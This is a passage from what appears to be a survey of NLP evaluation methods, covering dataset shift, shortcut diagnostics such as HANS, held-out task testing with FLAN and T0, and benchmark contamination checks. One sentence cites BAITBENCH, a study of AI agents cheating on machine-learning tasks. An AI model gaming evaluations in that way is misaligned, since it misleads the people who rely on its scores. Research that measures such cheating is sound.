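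Human scores do not settle how hard B is for a machine. Miller and colleagues had no training sets for the new sources, so they could not test a model trained on Amazon reviews, which might also have scored below the SQuAD level. They did check whether the new sets contained more questions of difficult kinds. If a model scores s_k on questions of kind k in the old set, and such questions make up a share q_k of the new one, the change in mix alone predicts a new score of

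Σ q_k · s_k

Questions that need world knowledge to connect differently worded phrases made up 8.3% of a SQuAD sample and 18.8% of an Amazon sample. But grouping questions by the reasoning they required explained almost none of the drop in score. Grouping them by type of answer, or by how far the grammar of the question differed from that of the passage, explained only a little. Models seem to have done worse within each kind of question, and grouping the questions cannot explain why.

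Comparing human scores is more informative when the datasets are also labelled differently. According to Miller and colleagues, human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA differ by 10 F1 points, so a failure to transfer cannot explain all of a model's drop between those two datasets.

### Hiding part of the input

An evaluator can look for shortcuts by training a classifier on only part of each input. In natural language inference, this usually means leaving out the premise. A classifier trained only on hypotheses has no information about whether they follow from their premises, so any score above the most-frequent-label baseline comes from patterns in the hypotheses.

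Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using words and word pairs as features. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI correctly, against baselines of 34.3% and 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and ten datasets. The table gives their test-set accuracies, except for MultiNLI, where they used the development set.

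| How the pairs arose | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote the hypotheses | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| People labelled existing or generated pairs | ADD-1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| | SciTail | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| | MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| | JOCI | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| A program converted data from another task | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 |
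| | SPR | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| | FN+ | 61.1 | 57.5 |

The advantage is largest on SNLI, and the workers' habits help explain it. They often wrote contradictions by adding "nobody" or "no", or by claiming someone was sleeping. Neutral hypotheses often contained a purpose or an extra adjective, and entailed ones used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example about two dogs in a field has "animals outdoors" in the entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

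A good score without the premise can be legitimate. SPR's hypotheses state, for instance, whether a participant in an event was aware of it, and general knowledge about judges and dismissals may be enough to guess the answer. Still, the classifier's score on SPR was higher than 80.6%, the best published result from a system that saw both sentences, so SPR is a poor test of inference.

Partial-input tests show that a shortcut exists, but not whether a full system uses it. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues called the test items that their partial-input classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". DIIN, a strong model of the time, scored 93.4 on SNLI's easy items and 72.7 on its hard ones. The gap is consistent with DIIN using the same clues, but the hard items may also be more difficult for other reasons. Deleting the easy items does not rid the dataset of shortcuts, because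 it can create new ones. For example, if one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word appears only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have learned little from small or poor training data. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) raises this possibility about its own new datasets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced ANLI, faced a similar question about its second and third rounds of items. On those rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 43.3 and 43.0 with both the premise and the hypothesis, and 42.6 and 41.5 with only the hypothesis. Poor training data was unlikely to be the reason, because the same training gave the model with both sentences about 86 on MultiNLI. The items were too hard for RoBERTa to gain much from the premise.

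To connect a shortcut with a particular drop, the evaluator should also test the partial-input classifier trained on A on B. If it does much worse there, as Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did outside SNLI, a full system that relied on the same clues would lose points too. The test can't detect shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as counting the words they share.

### Items on which the shortcut fails

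McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three shortcuts of that kind. In the first, a system assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. In the second, the hypothesis must be an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in the third it must be a complete grammatical unit within the premise. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed", so random guessing scores 50%.

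The table shows one failing example for each shortcut and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MultiNLI, in percent.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT, entailed pairs | BERT, pairs not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| Unbroken stretch | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
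| Grammatical unit | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT's overall accuracy is about 55%, close to chance, but the separate columns show that it almost always answered "entailed". Three other models did much the same. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely explanation, since a merely confused model would also have made many errors on the entailed pairs. McCoy and colleagues had also guarded against this problem by choosing verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the constructions they needed.

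They tested people to check that the items were fair. Crowdworkers scored 76%, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman's workers had reached on MultiNLI. Three linguists scored 97%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and the others (77%), so they probably weren't using the same shortcuts as the models.

MultiNLI's training data does little to discourage these shortcuts. Among the training pairs whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 support the first shortcut and 261 contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% in all six groups, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same. BERT could therefore learn these distinctions but had not learned them from MultiNLI.

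Some of that improvement was shallow. In one run, the added data included passive premises only in pairs that were not entailed. BERT's accuracy on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", then fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently replaced its old shortcut with a new one, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

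Later models did better on HANS but did not solve it. Dutt and colleagues trained several models on SNLI in 2024, and BERT-base scored 58.1% on HANS and RoBERTa-large 73.7%, although both scored above 90% on SNLI. Size alone may not be enough, since *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a finding that GPT-3 and the much smaller RoBERTa performed similarly on HANS after fine-tuning on MultiNLI. Even a perfect score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because HANS has been public since 2019 and may be in its training data.

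A failure on HANS does not show that the shortcut caused a drop between two ordinary datasets. Fewer than 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs have a hypothesis made entirely from the premise's words, so a system that does very badly on such pairs may lose few points elsewhere. An evaluator should find the items in B on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and check whether the system's errors are concentrated there. Calderon and colleagues conclude that sets of specially difficult items are useful for diagnosis but tend to exaggerate how much models' scores fall on naturally different text.

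### Whether a better first score predicts a better second one

Plotting many systems' scores on A against their scores on B can show whether progress on A carries over. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, the points lay close to a straight line for each new test set, with R² between 0.89 and 0.99. The slope was 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon. Each extra point on SQuAD therefore went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews, and models that scored higher on SQuAD lost less. BiDAF, an early model, fell from 77.2 to 56.2, while BERT-large fell from 92.7 to 80.8.

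The line can also be used to judge a single system, since a system above it does better on B than its score on A would predict. People were well above the lines for the three new kinds of text. Delphi, an MRQA competition entry trained on six question-answering datasets, was also well above the lines for Reddit and Amazon. Many other MRQA entries did no better than the line predicted, so extra training data did not reliably help. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores.

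Other tasks do not always give straight lines. Yuan and colleagues compiled BOSS, a suite of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. The table gives their scores for a DeBERTa model on finding names and a T5 model on the other four tasks. Scores are accuracy for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two.

| Task | Training dataset | Three shifted datasets |
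|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.9 | DynaSent 47.4, SemEval 49.9, SST 75.2 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments 87.2 | AdvCivil 57.5, Implicit Hate 63.8, ToxiGen 68.8 |
| Inference | MultiNLI 89.4 | ANLI 36.2, ContractNLI 37.1, WANLI 63.3 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD 79.9 | CoNLL 69.1, E-NER 48.0, WNUT 45.5 |
| Question answering | SQuAD 93.1 | AdversarialQA 51.2, NewsQA 63.8, SearchQA 37.5 |

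These drops are larger than an evaluator should expect from a typical related dataset, because the team favoured datasets where the trained model's score fell most. It left out Miller and colleagues' four test sets, on which the T5 model scored 89.0, about four points below its SQuAD score. The table also has no scores from systems trained on the shifted datasets, so it doesn't show how much of each drop comes from a harder dataset and how much from poor transfer.

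To obtain systems of different quality, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and how many parameters they trained. They found four patterns:

- On sentiment, finding names and most of the toxicity datasets, the two scores rose together along a line. Its slope was below 1, so the gap widened as models improved, the opposite of Miller and colleagues' result for Reddit and Amazon.
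- On question answering, the shifted score rose slowly at first and then much faster.
- On inference, the shifted score fell at first and later rose, forming a V.
- On AdvCivil, which consists of Civil Comments texts with added typos and distracting sentences, the shifted score fell as the original score rose.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts first and more of the real task later, which would explain the bend and the V. On AdvCivil, the changes to the text may destroy shortcuts that better-scoring models rely on more. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not measure shortcut use in the models it plotted, and it removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines. The V for ANLI also lies between about 28% and 38% accuracy, close to the chance level of 33%, so part of it may reflect different ways of guessing.

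The patterns still make it risky to extrapolate from a narrow range of systems. An evaluator with only weak inference models could conclude from the left side of the V that better MultiNLI scores make models worse on other datasets, while one with only strong models would conclude the opposite.

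## Testing on whole tasks left out of training

To test whether a model can perform a new task, and not just handle a new dataset, an evaluator has to leave a whole task out of training. Several teams did this in 2021 and 2022, using collections of dozens or hundreds of datasets.

### One format for every task

The first step is to rewrite every dataset with plain text as both input and output, so that one model can attempt them all. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) did this with templates in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. One of their inference templates turns a premise P and a hypothesis H into the question "If P is true, is it also true that H?", with the possible answers "yes", "maybe" and "no".

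The evaluator then sorts the datasets into families of similar tasks, trains a model on some families and tests it on the others. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, write the test as

M(I, x) = y

where M is the model, I the instructions for an unseen task, x an input and y the correct output. The training data contains no items from that task, so the model has only the instructions to go on, which may include a few worked examples.

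The definition of a task differs between collections. Mishra and colleagues' Natural Instructions has 61 tasks and 193,000 items, all from nine datasets. They count as a task each step that crowdworkers performed in building a dataset, such as writing a question or a wrong answer to it. Webson and colleagues count 12 tasks in 62 datasets.

### How the grouping decides the result

If a model trains on Quora Question Pairs and is tested on the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, the test measures only transfer between datasets, because the model has already been trained to judge paraphrases on hundreds of thousands of pairs.

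*SeqGPT* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested its models on 49 datasets left out of training, but the training data covered every task in them. Each doubling of the number of training datasets raised scores by about the same amount.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used a stricter rule in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, which introduced the model FLAN. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 families and counted a dataset as unseen only if training had included nothing from its family. When testing inference, they also removed paraphrase data from training because the two families are so similar (two sentences that mean the same thing entail each other). Webson and colleagues left paraphrase data in when they tested their model, T0, on inference, so by FLAN's rule inference was not fully unseen for T0.

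Mishra and colleagues compared four ways of splitting their tasks. They trained BART (140 million parameters) with and without instructions, and compared it with GPT-3, which they did not train on any of the tasks. The scores are ROUGE-L times 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order, even if other words come between them.

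| Left out of training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random tasks from each of six families | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-writing tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from QASC, a science dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the task of writing QASC questions | 20 | 56 | 33 |

The rows use different test items, so BART's 17 and 56 are not directly comparable. GPT-3 provides a rough check on difficulty, because its training was the same in every row. It scored 33 both on question writing in general and on writing QASC questions. BART scored 16 points below GPT-3 when its training included no question writing, and 23 points above when only the QASC version was left out. Most of that change probably comes from training on the 12 other question-writing tasks.

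A random split can hide the same problem. The verification family has only two tasks, so taking two from each family for testing left none for training. BART scored 7 on verification both with and without instructions. Ten of the 12 classification tasks stayed in training, and instructions raised the score on the two held-out tasks from 0 to 52. The average of 32 therefore combines scores from families BART had trained on and from one it had not.

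### Learning an unseen task from a few examples

In *CrossFit*, Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) set an easier test that lets the model learn from a few examples of the unseen task. They gathered 160 datasets and trained BART on some of them. They then fine-tuned it on each test dataset, with 16 examples per class for classification and 32 examples for most other tasks. The baseline was BART fine-tuned on the same examples without the earlier training.

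Because the datasets use different metrics, Ye and colleagues averaged relative gains. If b is the baseline score on a test dataset, a the score after the extra training and n the number of test datasets,

average relative gain = (1/n) · Σ (a − b)/b

If a score rises from 50 to 70 on one dataset (a 40% gain) and falls from 40 to 30 on another (a 25% loss), the average relative change is a gain of 7.5%. Datasets with low baselines can dominate this average, since a rise from 5 to 10 counts as 100% and a rise from 80 to 90 as only 12.5%.

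| Training datasets | Test datasets | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | 20 others at random | 35.1% |
| 57 for classification, none for inference | 8 for inference | 16.9% |
| 61 for classification, none for paraphrase | 4 for paraphrase | 18.2% |
| 42 for question answering, none for reading comprehension | 9 for reading comprehension | 32.8% |
| 29 for question answering, none with multiple choice | 22 with multiple choice | 12.2% |

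The random split gives the largest gain, but it also has the most training datasets, and the test datasets differ between rows. Results for single datasets are easier to compare. On RACE-High, a multiple-choice reading test, the gain was 26.7% under the random split and 7.3% when no multiple-choice data was in training. On ARC, a set of science questions, the gain rose from 1.3% under the random split to 6.5% when multiple-choice data was left out.

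Ye and colleagues also kept ten classification datasets for testing and varied the datasets used for training. Training on 45 other classification datasets gave a gain of 11.7%, and training on 45 datasets of other kinds gave 11.9%. They concluded that their grouping by format and purpose was flawed, because it did not capture which tasks help each other. This is a problem for any test with held-out families, because people decide which tasks belong to the same family, and a model may still learn what it needs for a held-out task from one they consider distant.

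### Gains without any examples

Wei and colleagues built FLAN by fine-tuning LaMDA-PT, a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, on datasets phrased as instructions. They called this instruction tuning. For each family of tasks they tested, they trained a separate model without that family's datasets. With the best of several instruction wordings, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples in the prompt.

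Comparing FLAN with untuned LaMDA-PT shows more about what the tuning did. The scores below are accuracies, except for translation, where they are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations. In the "with examples" column, the untuned model was given one example for IMDB and five for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, with examples | FLAN, no examples | Model trained on the task |
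|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 45.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 53.7 | 64.0 | 69.1 | 90.4 |
| DPR (pronouns) | 54.6 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.8 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 57.4 |

On SST-2 and French translation, five examples helped the untuned model almost as much as tuning on other tasks helped FLAN. The untuned model could evidently already judge sentiment and translate French, and tuning seems mainly to have taught it to do so on request. ANLI is better evidence that something more carried over from the other tasks, because examples did not help the untuned model there and tuning added eight points. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model handled ordinary instructions badly, so Wei and colleagues gave it GPT-3's prompts instead.

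Tuning did little for text-completion tasks, which models already learn to do in pretraining. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Instructions can even lower scores on such tasks. T0's median score on HellaSwag was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them.

T0 is a single model tested on four families of tasks left out of its training: inference, working out what pronouns refer to, sentence completion and word senses. With 11 billion parameters, it matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. The T0 scores are medians over many prompts, whereas GPT-3's published scores come from one prompt per dataset, which probably favoured GPT-3. GPT-3's published score on RTE is 63.5%, but Webson and colleagues got 58.8% with the same prompt through OpenAI's service. With nine other prompts, they got a median of 53.0%,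 which is close to chance.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these collections, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types contributed by 88 people. It sets aside 154 tasks from 12 types for testing, 119 of them in English. It also excludes any training task built from the same dataset as a test task, which leaves 757 training tasks for the English experiment. The resulting 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 ROUGE-L points on the English test tasks. Both models received a definition of each task and two examples.

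Tk-Instruct was trained on this prompt layout and InstructGPT was not, which may explain some of that lead. In Natural Instructions, changing the prompts reversed the ranking of two models. When the prompts included examples of wrong answers, BART beat GPT-3 by 32 to 24 on the random split. When Mishra and colleagues deleted those examples, GPT-3 rose to 44 and BART only to 35.

### Number of tasks, model size and instructions

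Training on more varied tasks usually improved scores on the tasks left out. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on three families of tasks left out of training while increasing the number of training families from one to seven. The average score rose with each added family except sentiment analysis and showed no sign of levelling off. They added the families with the most datasets first, and each addition also increased the total number of training datasets. In another experiment, they kept all seven families and used up to four datasets from each instead of one, which improved results by almost 10% on average. T0's median scores also rose on all five datasets examined when its training collection grew from 39 datasets to 55.

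Adding more examples of the same tasks helped much less. In CrossFit, using eight times as much data per training task improved the average relative gain by only about 4%. Similarly, variety had helped in mixed training for inference even when the amount of data stayed about the same.

The evidence on model size is less consistent. Instruction tuning improved FLAN's performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made it worse at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity. Yet T0 improved with only 3 billion parameters, and BART improved with 140 million when it was given instructions, so small size alone cannot explain FLAN's decline. Webson and colleagues point to T0's different pretraining and its more varied prompts, but they did not test either separately.

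Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions themselves mattered. FLAN averaged 55.2 over four task families left out of training. A model trained on the same data without instructions averaged 37.3, but it was at a disadvantage because it was given instructions only during testing. A fairer comparison is with a model given the task and dataset names in both training and testing, which averaged 47.0.

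In Natural Instructions, which part of the instructions helped depended on the task. Adding a definition to a one-line prompt raised BART's classification score from 7 to 50, while adding examples raised its question-writing score from 27 to 53. Training on more tasks improved BART's results on unseen tasks only when it had instructions. Even with instructions, its average score on unseen tasks was 32, less than half the 66 it reached when trained on each task separately.

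### Training tasks that teach too much or nothing

The same design now appears in tests of AI agents that learn from experience. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing in the same simulated workplace. The tasks depend on invented company rules, such as which customers get priority. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. The agent writes what it has learned into a text file, which a fresh agent reads before the test.

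Zhou and colleagues describe two errors in designing such tests. One is to include training tasks that already demonstrate the test procedure, since an improvement may then only mean that the agent reused a template. The other is to use training tasks that have nothing in common with the test, in which case a lack of improvement does not show whether the agent can learn. Natural Instructions seems to have come close to both errors. BART trained on 12 other question-writing tasks before it wrote QASC questions, and it may have had no training tasks relevant to verification.

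To avoid these errors, Zhou and colleagues kept a group only if an untrained agent scored about 40–60% on its test tasks, training added about 10–30 points and the final score stayed below 80%. This makes the groups informative, but it also favours groups where training helps. They selected the groups using GPT-5.5, so part of the 15.1 points it later gained from training tasks with correct answers is due to the selection. Other models also gained, from 5.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview to 16.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

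An agent can also learn a rule and apply it too widely. On a group of tasks about court administration, DeepSeek scored 73.9% when it repeated the training tasks with its notes. On the test tasks, it scored 39.8% with its notes and 48.4% without them. Certain fees were missing from a few training answers, so DeepSeek listed them as fees never to charge, although the right fees depended on the court and the date.

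GDPevo also compares how well two ways of learning transfer between subjects. Agents either studied correct answers, which Zhou and colleagues liken to supervised fine-tuning, or received scores for their own attempts, which they liken to reinforcement learning. The researchers took one group of tasks each from customer relations, business operations and finance, and tested the notes from each group on the other two. Notes based on correct answers lowered the score in five of six cases, by up to 5.0 points. Notes based on scored attempts raised it in three of six, by up to 6.5 points, and never lowered it by more than 1.0.

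Six cases from three groups are weak evidence, and the models' parameters never changed. So we cannot tell from this result whether training a model's parameters on one subject, such as mathematics, makes it better at others, or whether reinforcement learning does this better than supervised training.

### When no common task is certainly unseen

FLAN and T0 were not fine-tuned on the tasks left out, but both had first been pretrained on an enormous amount of web text. Webson and colleagues note that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is the kind of data used to train a model to answer questions from memory. They suspect that such material explains much of what pretrained models can do without examples.

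Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining text for test items and found no evidence that overlap had substantially affected their results. But such a search cannot rule out that a model learned the task during pretraining, because a model can learn to answer trivia questions from examples that are not in the test.

Comparing a tuned model with the untuned one it came from is still informative, because both had the same pretraining. FLAN's eight-point gain on ANLI is evidence that tuning on other tasks helped, even if the web text contained inference exercises. However, the score of 47.7 does not measure performance on a task absent from the model's training. Evaluators of finished commercial models often have no earlier version for comparison. The FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct collections are also public, so a developer may have trained on the tasks that those experiments left out.

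GDPevo avoids part of the problem by inventing the rules of its tasks, and its makers can replace tasks that have become public. Their automated process produced a second set of 120 tasks in under two days. The company rules in a new set are unfamiliar to any model, but the tasks still involve the familiar work of searching a database, comparing records and filling in a form.

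## Testing models that may have seen the benchmark

Evaluators usually have to interpret a score without knowing what the model was trained on. Exact copies of test items, reworded copies and ordinary training on similar problems can all raise a score, but each undermines different conclusions.

### Copies, rewordings and practice

If exact copies of test items are in the training data, the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose that a share c of the items has leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that it gets a share p of the others right. Its score is then

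c + (1 − c) · p

With c = 0.2 and p = 0.6, the model scores 68%, although it would answer only 60% of new questions correctly.

A reworded copy of a test question in the training data is harder to detect than an exact one, but it can still make the test result misleading. One question in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, concerns a man who "writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages he writes a year. A web page might instead say that Ana sends two friends three pages each, twice a week, and ask for her total over a year. The answer to both is 624. A model trained on Ana's version has to generalise across the change in wording, but its success on the original is still poor evidence about problems with a different structure.

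If a model has practised on thousands of word problems, none of them from the test, its score is still a fair estimate of its skill on new problems of the same kind. But it may not be fair to compare that model with one that has practised less. If only one of two models has practised multiple-choice questions, its higher score on a history exam does not show that it has learned more history.

Developers can provide such practice without training a model on the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by their resemblance to over 14,000 benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to the whole collection. The method finds related text rather than copies, since even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest example, where 1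 would mean a near-perfect match.

Developers can also adapt models to a test by using it repeatedly, and searching the training data would not reveal this. Miller and colleagues checked for this risk on SQuAD. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies cheating by AI agents on machine-learning tasks, lists it as a separate way for test information to reach a model.

### Searching the training data

Developers commonly search for long runs of words that occur in both a test item and a training document, and delete the matching documents. This finds exact copies with little computation. It would miss Ana's letters, which share no run of more than three words with the original question. Searching for shorter runs would catch more rewordings, but it would also flag many harmless phrases and standard formulas.

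To find near copies, developers can convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and look for texts with similar lists. They then have to choose how similar two lists must be for the texts to count as copies. A lower threshold catches more disguised copies but also removes more legitimate practice problems.

The marker string in BIG-bench's task files is a long random code, so developers can find and delete every document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the beginning of the code and see whether it produces the rest, which it could hardly do by guessing. But copies of the questions on other websites may lack the code, and a page that discusses the code may contain no questions. The marker also works only if developers filter for it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data,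 and left the benchmark out of its results.

Evaluators can also use only items written after the model's training ended, but they need to know the end date of every training stage. A new exam question may still closely resemble an old one. Sets of recent items are also often small. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions a year, and a score near 50% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

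### A decontamination check from 2026

In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined several of these searches. They generated 1,535 tasks for an agent that types commands into a computer, recorded another model's attempts at them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 2,852 of the recordings. Before training, they compared the task descriptions with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmark groups, including GSM8K, AIME and three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests this kind of work.

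- They looked for identical texts and for shared runs of 13 or 14 words, and found none.
- For near copies, they divided the number of five-word sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. The highest value was 0.006, where identical texts would score 1. A second measure, which compares the words and word pairs in two texts and gives rare ones more weight, reached at most 0.083.
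- A search for shared runs of eight symbols, designed to pick up formulas, found 405 pairs. More than half involved a set of cipher puzzles. Zou and colleagues used these matches only as leads, because short runs may be common formulas.
- From each benchmark group they took up to 20 of the closest pairs, 190 in all. A language model, gpt-5.6-luna, read both descriptions in full and judged whether one was a copy or light rewording of the other. It classified none of the pairs as contaminated or uncertain.

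The check makes long verbatim copying in the task descriptions very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against rewordings, because the language model read only those of the about five million possible pairs that shared words or symbols, and so might have missed a thoroughly reworded item. The comparison also left out the recorded attempts, which are what the model actually trained on, and everything Qwen3.5-27B had learned earlier.

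A check that finds no overlap between the training data and the benchmark also doesn't rule out an advantage from practice. The fine-tuned model gained 14.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on thousands of recordings of command-line work, which are practice for that benchmark even if no task overlaps. The practice seems to have helped more widely, since the model also gained 11.7 points on AutomationBench, a test of workplace tasks.

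### Writing the benchmark again

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can write new test items by following the benchmark's original procedure, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, hiring people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote another that took as many. Other people then solved the new problems independently. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, calling the new set GSM1k.

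A replication of this kind is informative only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When 19 people tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15-minute sessions, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, perhaps because the team discarded every problem on which the writer and the solver disagreed.

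The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's scored lower at nearly every size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models of mid-2024 lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did better on the new problems. For a model that scores around 70%, sampling error in the difference is about 3.6 points either way, which could explain a drop of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. Repeated drops within a family are more convincing than any single small gap, although related models may share training data.

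To see whether leaked items explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test questions:

(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of characters in the text, and p is the probability the model gives each piece of text given the pieces before it. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they trained on. Across models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop, so memorised items probably explain some of the drop.

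Two models were exceptions. Llemma, whose training data is public, had trained on a few GSM8K items but scored about as well on GSM1k, so a leak does not always inflate a score. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, yet it did not assign the test questions especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about the solutions without including the questions, so a score may be inflated even if the questions never leaked.

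Models with inflated scores could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They suggest that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, even if some test items leak.

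### New names and numbers

Writing a thousand problems is slow, and Zhang and colleagues paid their workers about $180,000. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and used a program to change the names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question, giving 50 tests of 100 questions. They also wrote longer versions with one or two extra clauses that affect the answer, and versions with an extra clause that has no effect on it.

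In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A second clause then takes 25% off bills above $10, which makes the answer $18.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The figures in brackets show the spread across the 50 tests, apparently as a standard deviation.

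| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 (3.6) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 (2.9) | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 (3.0) | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 89.0 | 82.5 (2.9) | 75.8 | 53.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 (1.9) | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
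| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 (1.6) | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 (1.8) | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Only the comparison between the first two columns of scores bears directly on contamination, because the later columns make the problems harder or add a distraction. Phi-2 lost 11.6 points and Gemma 2 lost 7.9, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 hardly changed. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the original score exceeded the average altered score by more than one standard deviation.

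Whether these drops are significant depends on the statistical test. Mirzadeh and colleagues first treated the original score as exact and found significant drops for most models. Critics replied that this score is based on only 100 questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the critics' preferred test. A rough alternative is to treat the original questions as a 51st version of the question set. Gemma 2's score on them is about 2.6 standard deviations above its average, which would be unusual by chance, while GPT-4o's is almost exactly average.

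All 21 models answered the same 100 questions, so their results are not independent. If the original numbers are slightly easier, many models will lose points on the altered versions even if they memorised nothing. The altered questions do have somewhat more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested two models on plain arithmetic and found addition nearly perfect up to four digits, which makes harder arithmetic a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

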